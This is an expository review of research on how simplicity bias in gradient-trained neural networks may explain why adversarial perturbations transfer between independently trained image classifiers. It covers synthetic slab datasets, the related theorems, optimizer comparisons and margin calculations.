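# Simplicity bias as a cause of adversarial weaknesses shared by independently trained networks

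## Adversarial examples, transfer and the preference for simple rules

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a neural network misclassifies it although its true class is unchanged. Other networks often misclassify the same input, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is surprising because the other networks may have different initial weights, architectures and training images. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its errors. One proposed explanation for transfer is that gradient descent favours the simplest rule that predicts the labels, so separate networks come to depend on the same fragile cue.

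Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and reported the first transfer results. For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network wrong. To test whether these changes were specific to a single training run, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks of the same shape on each. Changes just large enough to fool the first network on every test image transferred weakly, causing 5.9% errors in the second, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes by roughly half, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of the new size still caused under 3%. The enlarged changes caused 98% errors in a differently shaped network trained on the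 same half as the first. Transfer is therefore a matter of degree, and a transfer rate is hard to interpret without the size of the change.

The size of a change to an image is measured with a norm. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The maximum norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so an attacker limited by it can change every pixel as long as none changes by much. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that these small changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that pushes the total toward the wrong answer, the total shifts by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the maximum norm of the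 change stays at ε. In a simple linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could move by 0.25.

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that causes errors when added to many different inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one for each of six image classifiers, changing pixel values by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each perturbation changed its network's labels for between 78% and 94% of 50,000 photographs not used to compute it. The perturbation made for one network, VGG-19, also changed the labels of more than half the photographs in each of the other five. But a single network has many such perturbations. Five that the researchers computed for one network looked alike but were nearly at right angles to one another, which makes it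 hard to trace them all to one shared direction.

### Why aligned gradients produce transfer

A short calculation shows what two networks must have in common for an attack to carry over. Write L(x) for the target network's loss on an input x, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Write g for the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, which is a list of slopes, one for each pixel. For a small change δ,

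L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

The attacker cannot see the target and has only a substitute network, whose gradient is ĝ. If the Euclidean size of the change may not exceed ε, the change that most increases the substitute's loss points straight along its gradient: δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖. Putting this into the target's formula gives

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would have achieved ε‖g‖. So cos θ is the fraction of the damage that survives the move from one network to the other, and it is the usual measure of gradient alignment. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result and found that better-aligned substitutes did produce attacks that transferred better. Under the maximum norm the best change is ε times the sign of each slope, and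 a similar comparison takes the place of the cosine.

Two random directions in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, with either sign equally likely. Even a modest alignment of 0.3 between separately trained networks would therefore need an explanation.

The other factor, ‖g‖, depends only on the target. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights, shrinks a network's input gradients and makes it harder to fool. Because a raw transfer rate reflects both factors, a change to training that lowers transfer may have led the networks to rely on different things, or may only have made the target's gradients smaller.

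Most modern networks are built from units that make the whole function piecewise linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces, with more breaks between them than along a random direction. This refutes the strictest form of the linear view, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. The paper also notes that the straight-line approximation only requires the gradient to stay roughly constant between them.

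A cosine measures how closely two trained networks align, but not why they do. They may have aligned because they learned from similar data, because training pushed both towards the same kind of rule, or for both reasons. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same training set would yield. They tested this by giving adversarial examples made for a deep network to two shallow networks, one linear and one strongly non-linear. When the linear classifier and the deep network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the non-linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transfer but not all of it. This is close to the simplicity account, because a linear rule is about as simple as a rule can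 be. But Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the stability of the linear rule to the ability of learning methods to generalize from one sample of the data to another, so their explanation also depends heavily on the data.

### Simplicity as an explanation of generalization

Researchers first took an interest in simplicity because it might explain why networks generalize. Large networks have more adjustable weights than training examples, and can fit even random labels perfectly. Countless rules therefore fit any training set, and most of them are useless on new inputs, yet training tends to find a useful one. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards simple rules, and it would explain why the chosen rule works on new inputs if the world's regularities are mostly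 simple.

Several kinds of evidence appeared within about a year. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random start and for a single pass through the data. With real images, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When random noise replaced the images, differences in how often each example was classified correctly looked like chance. They inferred that real data contain patterns that networks learn before they begin to memorize.

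Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network without training it. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs and could express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions of those inputs. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies varied over many orders of magnitude, and every common function had a short description.

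*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) separates two explanations of the simplicity bias. One attributes it to the architecture, under which most settings of the weights give simple functions, and the other to the course of learning. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that many people credit gradient descent, although work on untrained networks shows that architecture alone can produce the bias. The two causes may well reinforce each other. The distinction matters to anyone trying to remove the bias, who has to decide whether to change the architecture or the training procedure. It matters little for explaining the shared weakness, because separately trained networks usually have both in common.

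### What "simple" means

The word has at least five meanings in this literature.

- A rule is simple if its boundary has few straight pieces. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, apply this to a feature, meaning a function of the input that a classifier can use to predict the label. They count the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. One cut is the minimum. A slab feature, on which the two classes occupy alternating intervals, needs several.
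- A function is simple if it has low frequency, which means that it varies slowly across the space of inputs. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to reproduce a sum of slow and fast sine waves. It fitted the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were larger.
- A function is simple if its output is not sensitive to small changes in the input. Arpit and colleagues measured complexity as the share of data points that have an adversarial example within a fixed distance.
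- A function is simple if it has a short description. The ideal measure is the length of the shortest program that computes it, which nobody can calculate in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a compression method as a stand-in.
- A pattern is simple if networks learn it early. This is convenient in practice, but it turns the claim that networks learn simple things first into a tautology.

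Different measures of simplicity often agree. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several measures all correlated when applied to the same functions, though they differed in which regularities they detected. The measures can disagree more in larger networks. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) gradually smoothed the units of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one version of the model, the ratio of sensitivity to coarse image content to sensitivity to fine content rose from 1.59 to 2.42, which they interpreted as a growing simplicity bias. An older measure based on overall sensitivity stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 throughout.

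"Low frequency" can describe either the function a network has learned or the detail within an image. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) distinguishes the two. For example, a network's output could change slowly and smoothly as a fine texture fades into an image. The learned function would then have low frequency even though it depends on high-frequency detail.

The most serious conflict here is between measuring simplicity by counting a boundary's pieces and measuring it by sensitivity. A single straight boundary that passes very close to most of the data is as simple as possible by Shah and colleagues' count, but complex by Arpit and colleagues' measure, because nearly every point has an adversarial example nearby. The sensitivity measure makes simple rules robust by definition, which rules out the claim that simplicity causes adversarial weakness.

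### The puzzle of the maximum margin

A data point's margin is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, so no change smaller than the margin can flip its label. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on a standard loss drives a linear classifier towards the boundary with the largest possible margin. The weights keep growing, because scaling them up always lowers the loss, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains in a restatement of the result that their direction converges, and the direction determines the boundary. This offers an explanation of why training generalizes. As Shah and colleagues point out, it also suggests that trained classifiers should resist small changes, which real networks do not.

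The theorem guarantees the largest Euclidean margin that a straight boundary can have, but that margin may still be small, which explains part of the puzzle. The rest depends on what "margin" means for a network with hidden layers. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extends the result to a broad class of such networks, but the margin there measures the network's scores on the training points relative to the overall size of its weights. In a linear classifier, getting the same scores with smaller weights means that the points are farther from the boundary, but this doesn't necessarily hold in a network with a hidden layer.

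*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. The paper considers networks with one hidden layer and training points that are nearly at right angles to one another, each of length √d in d dimensions. A network that gives each training point its own hidden unit is robust on such data, since an attacker needs a change of size proportional to √d to flip a label. Gradient descent, idealized as taking infinitely small steps, converges instead to a network that smaller changes can fool. In the most extreme case the paper describes, a change whose size does not grow with d flips the label of every training point. The kind of margin maximization that deep networks perform therefore gives no general protection against adversarial examples. It remains to explain what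 fragile rule the networks have learned, and why separate networks learn the same one.

### Three accounts of the shared weakness

Shah and colleagues answer that networks pick the same simple feature. They give the example of a classifier that must tell white swans from bears. It could use colour, a simple rule that works except on polar bears, or shape, a complicated rule that works almost always. Using artificial datasets, they argue that trained networks can rely on the simplest feature alone, even when other features predict the label equally well. A boundary that used all the features would have a larger margin. If every network relies on the same feature alone, a single change that reverses it should fool them all on many inputs. They describe it as a conjecture that real image classifiers behave this way.

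In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial weaknesses to the training data. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network can use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. They argue that image datasets contain many non-robust features, which predict the label on ordinary inputs but stop doing so after a small adversarial change. Any two good learners are likely to find similar non-robust features, so the same attack works on both. This explanation doesn't require the features to be simple or the learner to have a special preference for them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples may have other causes.

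Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, give the remaining account, which does not require any brittle feature in the data. They argue that gradient descent tends to give each hidden unit a blend of many features when it could have learned them separately. Each feature might be hard to reverse alone, but an attacker can shift the input slightly against all of them at once, and the small shifts add up along the blended direction. The result of Vardi and colleagues fits this account, because the change that defeats their networks is a sum of all the training inputs, each with a plus or minus sign according to its label. This change depends only on the training set, so it is the same for every network that the theorem covers, whatever its width or starting weights. The theorem is limited to networks with one hidden layer and, roughly, to datasets with fewer examples than input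 dimensions, although in their experiments the same change also worked on much larger datasets. Li and colleagues list simplicity bias among the phenomena they consider closely related to feature averaging, so evidence for one of these two accounts need not count against the other.

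## Experiments that offer networks a simple and a complex feature

Nobody can list every feature that predicts a label in real photographs, so it is hard to tell which ones a network uses. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by building datasets with features they had designed. In the main datasets, one feature is simpler than all the others, but the others would be enough to predict the label without it. The simplicity account of shared weaknesses depends heavily on how networks behaved on these datasets.

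### How the datasets work

The datasets combine one-dimensional blocks of three kinds. In a linear block, positive examples are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a threshold at zero separates them. A noisy linear block is the same except that a fraction p of the examples from both classes lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The classes are indistinguishable there, so the best possible accuracy from this block is 1 − p/2. In a k-slab block, the two classes occupy k alternating intervals. With three slabs, for example, the negative examples are in the middle and the positive ones are on both sides.

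By Shah and colleagues' count, a linear block needs one linear piece, a 5-slab block needs four and a 7-slab block needs six. The gap between neighbouring intervals is the same in every noiseless block, so the closest examples of opposite classes are no farther apart in a linear block than in a slab block.

Shah and colleagues usually gave each example 50 coordinates, one block per coordinate. In their LMS-5 dataset, one coordinate is linear and the other 49 are 5-slabs. In MS-(5,7), one is a 5-slab and 49 are 7-slabs, so even the simplest feature is fairly complicated. Any one coordinate can predict the label perfectly.

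Before training, they multiply every example by a random rotation matrix. This preserves all distances, and therefore all margins, but each number the network receives is now a mixture of all 50 features. Each feature is a direction in the input space that the network has to find.

A third dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, has 50,000 training images, each with an MNIST digit above a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Images in one class always pair a zero with a car, and images in the other pair the digit one with a truck. The digit serves as the simple feature, like the linear block, and the photograph as the complex one, like the slabs. This ranking is an analogy, since Shah and colleagues do not count the pieces needed to separate cars from trucks. Paren (2026) points out in *Sometimes less is more* that their definition of simplicity is hard to apply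 outside toy datasets.

### Testing what a network depends on

To test whether a network depends on a feature, Shah and colleagues replace that feature's value in every test example with a value drawn at random from the whole dataset. The feature keeps its usual range but is no longer related to the label. The network's accuracy on the altered examples is called its randomized accuracy. If it falls to 50%, the level expected from guessing, the network cannot classify the examples without that feature. If randomizing all the other features at once leaves accuracy unchanged, the network was not using them.

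Accuracy can miss a network's weak dependence on a feature, because randomizing that feature may move the scores closer to the decision boundary without moving them across it. The researchers therefore also report AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one when the classes are equally common. They also compare the distribution of scores before and after randomizing. A network that used both kinds of feature should keep an AUC well above 0.5 when only the simple one is randomized.

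None of the networks did. The table gives the AUC for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples.

| Dataset | Simplest feature | Other features | Networks | AUC, simplest feature randomized | AUC, all others randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | linear | 5-slabs | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
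| MS-(5,7) | 5-slab | 7-slabs | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | photograph | four standard image classifiers | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Randomizing all the complex features left even the distribution of scores practically unchanged. The number of complex features made no difference. A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units used only the simple feature when given 249 complex ones as well, and a smaller network did the same when given one linear coordinate and one 7-slab. Shah and colleagues therefore call the bias extreme.

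The networks could learn the complex features. Without the simple feature in the synthetic data, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on the slabs with the same number of training examples. GoogLeNet, one of the four image classifiers, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it saw only the photographs. When it saw both halves, it used the digit and ignored the photograph. Two other pairings of digits and photographs showed the same pattern, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54 after the researchers randomized the digits.

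MNIST-CIFAR is weaker evidence of simplicity bias than the synthetic datasets. The digit predicts the label almost perfectly and the photograph slightly less well, so a network could rely on the digit because it is more accurate rather than because it is simpler. In LMS-5 and MS-(5,7), all the features are equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain which one a network uses.

### Why the slab weight stays small

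Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a stripped-down dataset with a linear coordinate, a 3-slab coordinate and noise. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and s is a random sign. The coordinates of an example x are

x₁ = y

x₂ = s if y = 1, and 0 if y = −1

x₃, …, x_d = independent Gaussian noise

Either of the first two coordinates alone determines the label. For x₂, the label depends on whether the coordinate is zero. A network with a large margin would give both coordinates equal weight.

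The network has k hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule is called ReLU. The output f(x) adds up the units, with output weights v of 1/√k or −1/√k that never change. Training adjusts only the input weights, which start out small and random, and uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). The theorem assumes at least on the order of d² training examples, a large fresh batch for every step, and an input dimension d that is large compared with √k·log k. After a small number of steps the test error is tiny, and with high probability the input weights of every hidden unit have these sizes:

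- linear coordinate: about 2/√k
- slab coordinate: at most of order 1/(√(dk)·log d)
- all the noise coordinates together: at most of order 1/(√k·log d)

The linear weight is therefore at least order √d times larger than the slab weight. The slab weight hardly changes from its random starting value.

The first step of gradient descent shows why. At the start, every example has a positive hinge loss. The change in a hidden unit's weight on coordinate j is then proportional to

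v × the average of y·x_j over all examples, counting only those on which the unit is active

For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ = y² = 1 on every example, so every example on which the unit is active pushes the weight in the same direction. The unit starts out active on about half of the examples, so the total push is about v/2. For the slab coordinate, y·x₂ is 0 on negative examples and s on positive ones. Since s is equally often 1 and −1, the pushes cancel. The slab coordinate predicts the label perfectly but has no linear correlation with it, and the first step depends almost entirely on linear correlation.

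The cancellation is not quite exact. A unit that happens to start with a positive slab weight w₂ is slightly more likely to be active when s = 1. The push on its slab weight is then

(v/4) × [Φ((w₁ + w₂)/‖w̄‖) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/‖w̄‖)]

where w̄ stands for the unit's weights on the noise coordinates and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At the start, w₂ is only about 1/√d as large as ‖w̄‖, so this push is weaker than the linear one by a factor of order √d. After one step w₁ is much larger than ‖w̄‖. Both values of Φ are then close to 1, or both close to 0, and their difference almost vanishes. The slab weight had a brief chance to grow, and the growth of the linear weight ended it.

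This explanation fits the experiments with a linear feature but not MS-(5,7). Slabs with an odd number of intervals are symmetric about zero, so neither the 5-slab nor the 7-slabs have any linear correlation with the label. Shah and colleagues also gave the two classes equal variance by adjusting the proportion of examples in each interval, so the squared coordinate isn't correlated with the label either. The networks still relied on the 5-slab every time, so something other than linear correlation must favour it, and the theorem does not show what.

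The theorem also covers only a short stretch of training. In the proof, y·f(x) grows by about η/4 per step, where η is the step size, and the analysis ends after roughly 4/η steps, just before y·f(x) reaches 1. This is a natural place to stop for the hinge loss, because an example contributes no gradient once y·f(x) exceeds 1. The logistic loss that most classifiers use never reaches zero, so the weights keep changing. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues on linear classifiers covers this later phase, in which the margin grows. The experiments don't show what happens then either, because Shah and colleagues stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01.

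### Changing the training recipe

Shah and colleagues then changed the training setup to test whether the result depended on it. They trained fully connected networks with three optimizers: SGD, Adam and RMSProp. The last two scale the step for each weight separately. They combined each optimizer with four activation functions, the rules that turn a hidden unit's weighted sum into its output. Across all the combinations and two datasets, the AUC after randomizing the simplest feature stayed between 0.495 and 0.502. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had no effect, and neither did changing the strength of the penalty on large weights. Multiplying the starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 also left the AUC near 0.5.

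These checks cover only the usual choices, so a less common activation function could still change the bias. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* describes ReLU as critical to the bias in typical architectures and presents a method that changes the bias by learning a new activation function for each dataset. Three of the four functions that Shah and colleagues tried were ReLU or close variants, and the fourth was tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve.

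Only changing the starting weights made a clear difference. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on 7-slabs alone until it was perfectly accurate. They then replaced a slab coordinate that it wasn't using with a linear coordinate and continued training. They repeated this with starting weights that were mixtures of the trained network and a random one. When the trained network made up less than half of the mixture, the final network used only the linear coordinate. With a larger share, it kept some dependence on the slabs, though much less than it began with. Even the slab-trained network with no random weights mixed in also came to use the linear coordinate. Shah and colleagues suggest that this was possible because its loss was not quite zero, so the gradient could still change its weights.

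This fits the theorem, in which a slab weight stays small because it starts small. A network that already has large slab weights can keep some of them. The extreme result therefore describes networks trained from random weights on all the features at once. A network first trained on other data may already have weights that respond to complex features.

### When the simple feature is less accurate

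Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which relying on the simple feature lowers accuracy, unlike in the experiments above. One coordinate is a noisy linear block with p = 0.1, which allows at most 95% accuracy, and the other 49 are 7-slabs, each of which allows 100%. With 40,000 training examples, networks trained on the slabs alone reached about 100% accuracy on new data.

With the noisy linear coordinate present, the networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy. These were the best results across 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each of six network shapes, with training runs of up to 10 million updates. Randomizing the linear coordinate reduced accuracy to 50%. Most of the networks had fitted more than 99% of their training examples, including most of those in the ambiguous strip. They must have memorized the examples in the strip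 rather than learned to use the slabs, because a rule based on the slabs would also have worked on new examples.

Shah and colleagues note that this does not prove SGD can never find the slabs. More data might change the outcome. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, where the best rule minimizes the combined length of a description of the rule and a description of the labels it fails to predict. With few examples, a simple rule that makes some errors gives the shortest total. As the dataset grows, the errors take more space to describe, and eventually a complex rule gives a shorter total. On partly synthetic data, they found that networks moved between features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

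A rough count suggests that compression does not fully explain the noisy case. About 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples fall in the ambiguous strip, and recording their labels takes about one bit each, or 4,000 bits. A rule that uses a single slab coordinate needs 50 numbers for its direction and six for its cuts, which comes to about 1,800 bits even at 32 bits per number. The slab rule should therefore already have been the shorter description, although the comparison depends on how one counts the bits in a rule. The networks probably stayed with the linear coordinate because gradient descent could not easily reach the slabs from there.

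The architecture may also matter. Shah and colleagues did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Paren compared transformers with fully connected networks on parity features, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Like a slab, a parity of several bits has no linear correlation with the label. Transformers did better with noisy features but had difficulty learning complex, highly predictive ones even with large amounts of data, while the fully connected networks improved steadily as the data grew. Paren interprets this as a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. However, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used a different learning rate and regularization, so the difference may not be due to architecture alone.

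### Theory for longer training

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, extended the theorem to unlimited training time. Their dataset replaces the exact values of the linear and 3-slab coordinates with overlapping Gaussian clusters. The negative class forms one cluster and the positive class forms two, placed symmetrically above and below the horizontal axis. Because the clusters overlap, the most accurate boundary is bent and uses both coordinates. They proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps still ends with a straight boundary that uses only the linear coordinate. All the hidden units end up pointing along that coordinate's axis, in one direction or the other.

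In this setting, the bias lasts to the end of training and reduces accuracy somewhat. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss equal to −y·f(x), which gives every example equal weight however well the network classifies it. With the logistic loss, examples that the network already classifies confidently count for less, so the remaining errors could in principle push the network towards using the slab. When Vasudeva and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in experiments, networks trained with gradient descent and Adam still learned different solutions.

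In both of these datasets, a single cut along one coordinate nearly separates the classes. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, dropped this requirement. They showed that when a network with one hidden layer starts from very small weights, a few groups of hidden units soon outgrow the rest. The units in each group point in the same direction, and these directions depend on the data, not on the number of units. Tsoy and Konstantinov then studied a dataset in which the positive examples cluster at opposite ends of one axis and the negative examples at opposite ends of another, so no straight boundary can separate them. Under an assumption about how a four-unit network behaves, which they checked by experiment, all but four directions in the large network become negligible, even with the logistic loss and unlimited training.

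The theorem supports the word "extreme" in one sense, because a network with thousands of units behaves like one with four. But the network needs all four directions to classify this data, and the dataset has no additional, more complex feature that it could ignore. The theorem is about how few directions a network uses, which is related to but different from whether it uses a linear feature or a slab.

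A more basic limit is that the main datasets were designed to contain a single simplest feature. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which all the coordinates were 5-slabs, networks with different random starts came to depend on different coordinates. The bias makes separate networks agree only when one feature is clearly simpler than the others, and nobody has shown that natural images contain such a feature.

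### Optimizers that treat features more evenly

Newer results conflict with Shah and colleagues' conclusion about the role of the optimizer. Vasudeva and colleagues also analysed a simplified Adam that moves every weight by the same amount at each step, using only the sign of the gradient to set the direction. On their Gaussian data it learned both coordinates and produced a bent boundary, which under some conditions provably makes fewer errors than the straight one. The first-step calculation suggests that this happens because ordinary gradient descent barely moves a slab weight, whose gradient is tiny, while the sign-based method moves it a full step regardless of the gradient's size.

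Yet the Adam networks of Shah and colleagues did not use the slabs at all. The random rotation is a likely reason. In the data of Vasudeva and colleagues, each feature is a single input coordinate, so the slab has its own weights, and Adam updates them with full-sized steps. In rotated data, every input contains a share of every feature. The strong gradient from the linear feature then determines the sign of the update at most inputs, and the slab's contribution disappears. If this is right, Adam's advantage depends on whether features line up with individual inputs. The linear coordinate in Shah and colleagues' check was also perfectly accurate, whereas the slab in the Gaussian data helps to correct errors.

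The same dispute has arisen over Muon, a recent optimizer that some developers of large language models have adopted. Muon treats each layer's update as a matrix, which is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and makes all the strengths equal. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared it with gradient descent in networks without activation functions. Gradient descent learns the strongest direction in the data first and then makes little progress for a long time before learning the next, whereas a simplified Muon learns all of them at the same speed. They argue that Muon therefore lacks this kind of simplicity bias. When they trained a convolutional network on digits that each carried an extra bright pixel marking the class, the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon relied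 more on the pixel.

The last experiment is hard to reconcile with a definition of simplicity based on counting pieces. SGD favoured the handwritten shape over a pixel that is either on or off, even though such a pixel is about as simple as a feature can be.

But Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a small fully connected network with Muon on MNIST-CIFAR and found that it ignored the photographs, just as networks trained in the usual way did. Batch size may explain why the two findings differ. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that Muon learns directions in parallel when it computes each step from the whole dataset. With small batches, noise in the gradient makes it learn the stronger directions first, and the simplicity bias returns. That paper's mathematics concerns simple matrix problems, so this explanation of Yunis's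 result is still a guess. Together, these studies suggest that the choice of optimizer can weaken the bias on some data but does not reliably remove it.

### What networks keep of the ignored feature

Yunis repeated the original MNIST-CIFAR experiment but tested the network by swapping the digits rather than randomizing them, so that every photograph appeared with the digit of the opposite class. This raised the error rate to nearly 100%, whereas swapping the photographs barely changed it. The two strongest directions in the network's first layer detected the digit and responded little to the photograph.

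He then trained a series of new networks on the same data. After each round he took the three strongest directions in each weight matrix and barred later networks from using them. The early networks found other ways to read the digits. When few of these were left, later networks used the photographs instead, and by the late rounds swapping the photographs caused errors on at least 60% of images. Accuracy on new images fell because the photographs are harder to classify. These results support the view that the networks had ignored a feature they could have learned. The method did not work on larger image classifiers, where the restricted networks were no more varied than networks trained from different random starts.

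A network's hidden layers can represent a feature that doesn't affect its output. To test for this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from the network's internal activity. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on images that always paired each of the ten digits with its own CIFAR class. On test images with random pairings, probes identified the digit about 99% of the time and the photograph's class at most about 45% of the time. Guessing the class would give 10%, and ResNet-18 trained on the photographs alone reaches around 90%.

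The network therefore kept some information about the photograph, though it is unclear how much of this was learned. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input, and a probe can learn part of the classification itself. Yunis's probes told cars from trucks with 65% accuracy in networks from the early rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. He warns that such figures are probably too high because his probe was nearly as powerful as the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that one version of their probe lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy between the 64th and the 256th pass through the data, which they interpret as the network losing information that its random starting weights had preserved. A second version, trained without a penalty on large weights, lost no accuracy but needed much larger weights to read the same information.

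## From one shared feature to one shared weakness

Shah and colleagues argue that a network relying on one feature loses margin, which makes it fragile, and that attacks transfer between networks because the networks rely on the same feature. This explanation of transfer also requires the same feature to be the simplest for different networks.

### How much margin a network gives up

The loss of margin is easy to calculate for LMS-5, the dataset with one linear coordinate and 49 5-slabs. On every coordinate, a gap of 0.2 separates neighbouring intervals of opposite classes. A rule that uses only the linear coordinate has its boundary at zero, in the middle of the gap, so the closest examples are 0.1 away. An attacker can flip the rule's predictions for these examples by moving that coordinate slightly more than 0.1.

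A rule that uses every coordinate can do much better. Two examples of opposite classes differ by at least 0.2 on each of the 50 coordinates, so the Euclidean distance between them is at least

√(50 × 0.2²) = 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.41

Suppose a rule gives each input the label of the class whose region is nearer. To change an example's label, an attacker must move it at least half the distance between the two regions. This minimum is the rule's margin, and it equals 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71, seven times the margin of the linear rule. Shah and colleagues describe a similar rule that averages 50 small classifiers, one for each coordinate. Its margin also grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, because an attacker has to change a large share of the coordinates to flip the average.

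The difference can be even larger if the simple feature has a narrow gap. With a gap of 0.02 on the linear coordinate and 0.2 on the slabs, the linear rule has a margin of 0.01, while a rule that uses every coordinate reaches about 0.70. Shah and colleagues note that their theorem holds even when the gap on the linear coordinate is much smaller than the gap on the slab. A network can therefore lose nearly all of the available margin by relying on a simpler feature.

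These figures describe the closest examples. The average example in LMS-5 is 0.55 from the linear rule's boundary, so a change of 0.1 flips very few labels. The sevenfold gain from using every coordinate also depends on limiting the attacker by the Euclidean norm, which counts a change to many coordinates as larger than the same change to one. If the attacker may instead move all 50 original coordinates by slightly more than 0.1 each, no accurate rule can protect the closest examples, because opposite classes are only 0.2 apart on each coordinate.

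### One perturbation for several architectures

Shah and colleagues tested the argument with universal perturbations of limited Euclidean size. If a network relies only on the simplest feature, changing anything else does not help to fool it. The simplest feature received 99.6% of the permitted change in LMS-5 (the linear coordinate), 99.9% in MS-(5,7) (the single 5-slab) and 99.3% in MNIST-CIFAR (the digit half of the image). The MNIST-CIFAR perturbation, computed for the image classifier DenseNet121, changed only a few pixels of the digit.

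On the two synthetic datasets, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all had essentially the same universal perturbation. This almost follows from how much of each perturbation lies along one axis. If 99.6% of a perturbation's length lies along an axis, it points within about 5 degrees of that axis. Two such perturbations that point the same way along the axis are at most about 10 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.98. By comparison, two random directions in 50 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude.

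The same reasoning does not work for MNIST-CIFAR. The digit half covers 1,024 pixel positions, so two networks could identify the digit from different pixels. When Yunis prevented networks from using the directions that earlier networks had found, the next networks learned other ways to identify the digits. Shah and colleagues also report the universal perturbation for only one architecture on this dataset. Their evidence that architectures share a perturbation therefore comes from data in which the simplest feature is a single direction, so any network that uses the feature must use that direction.

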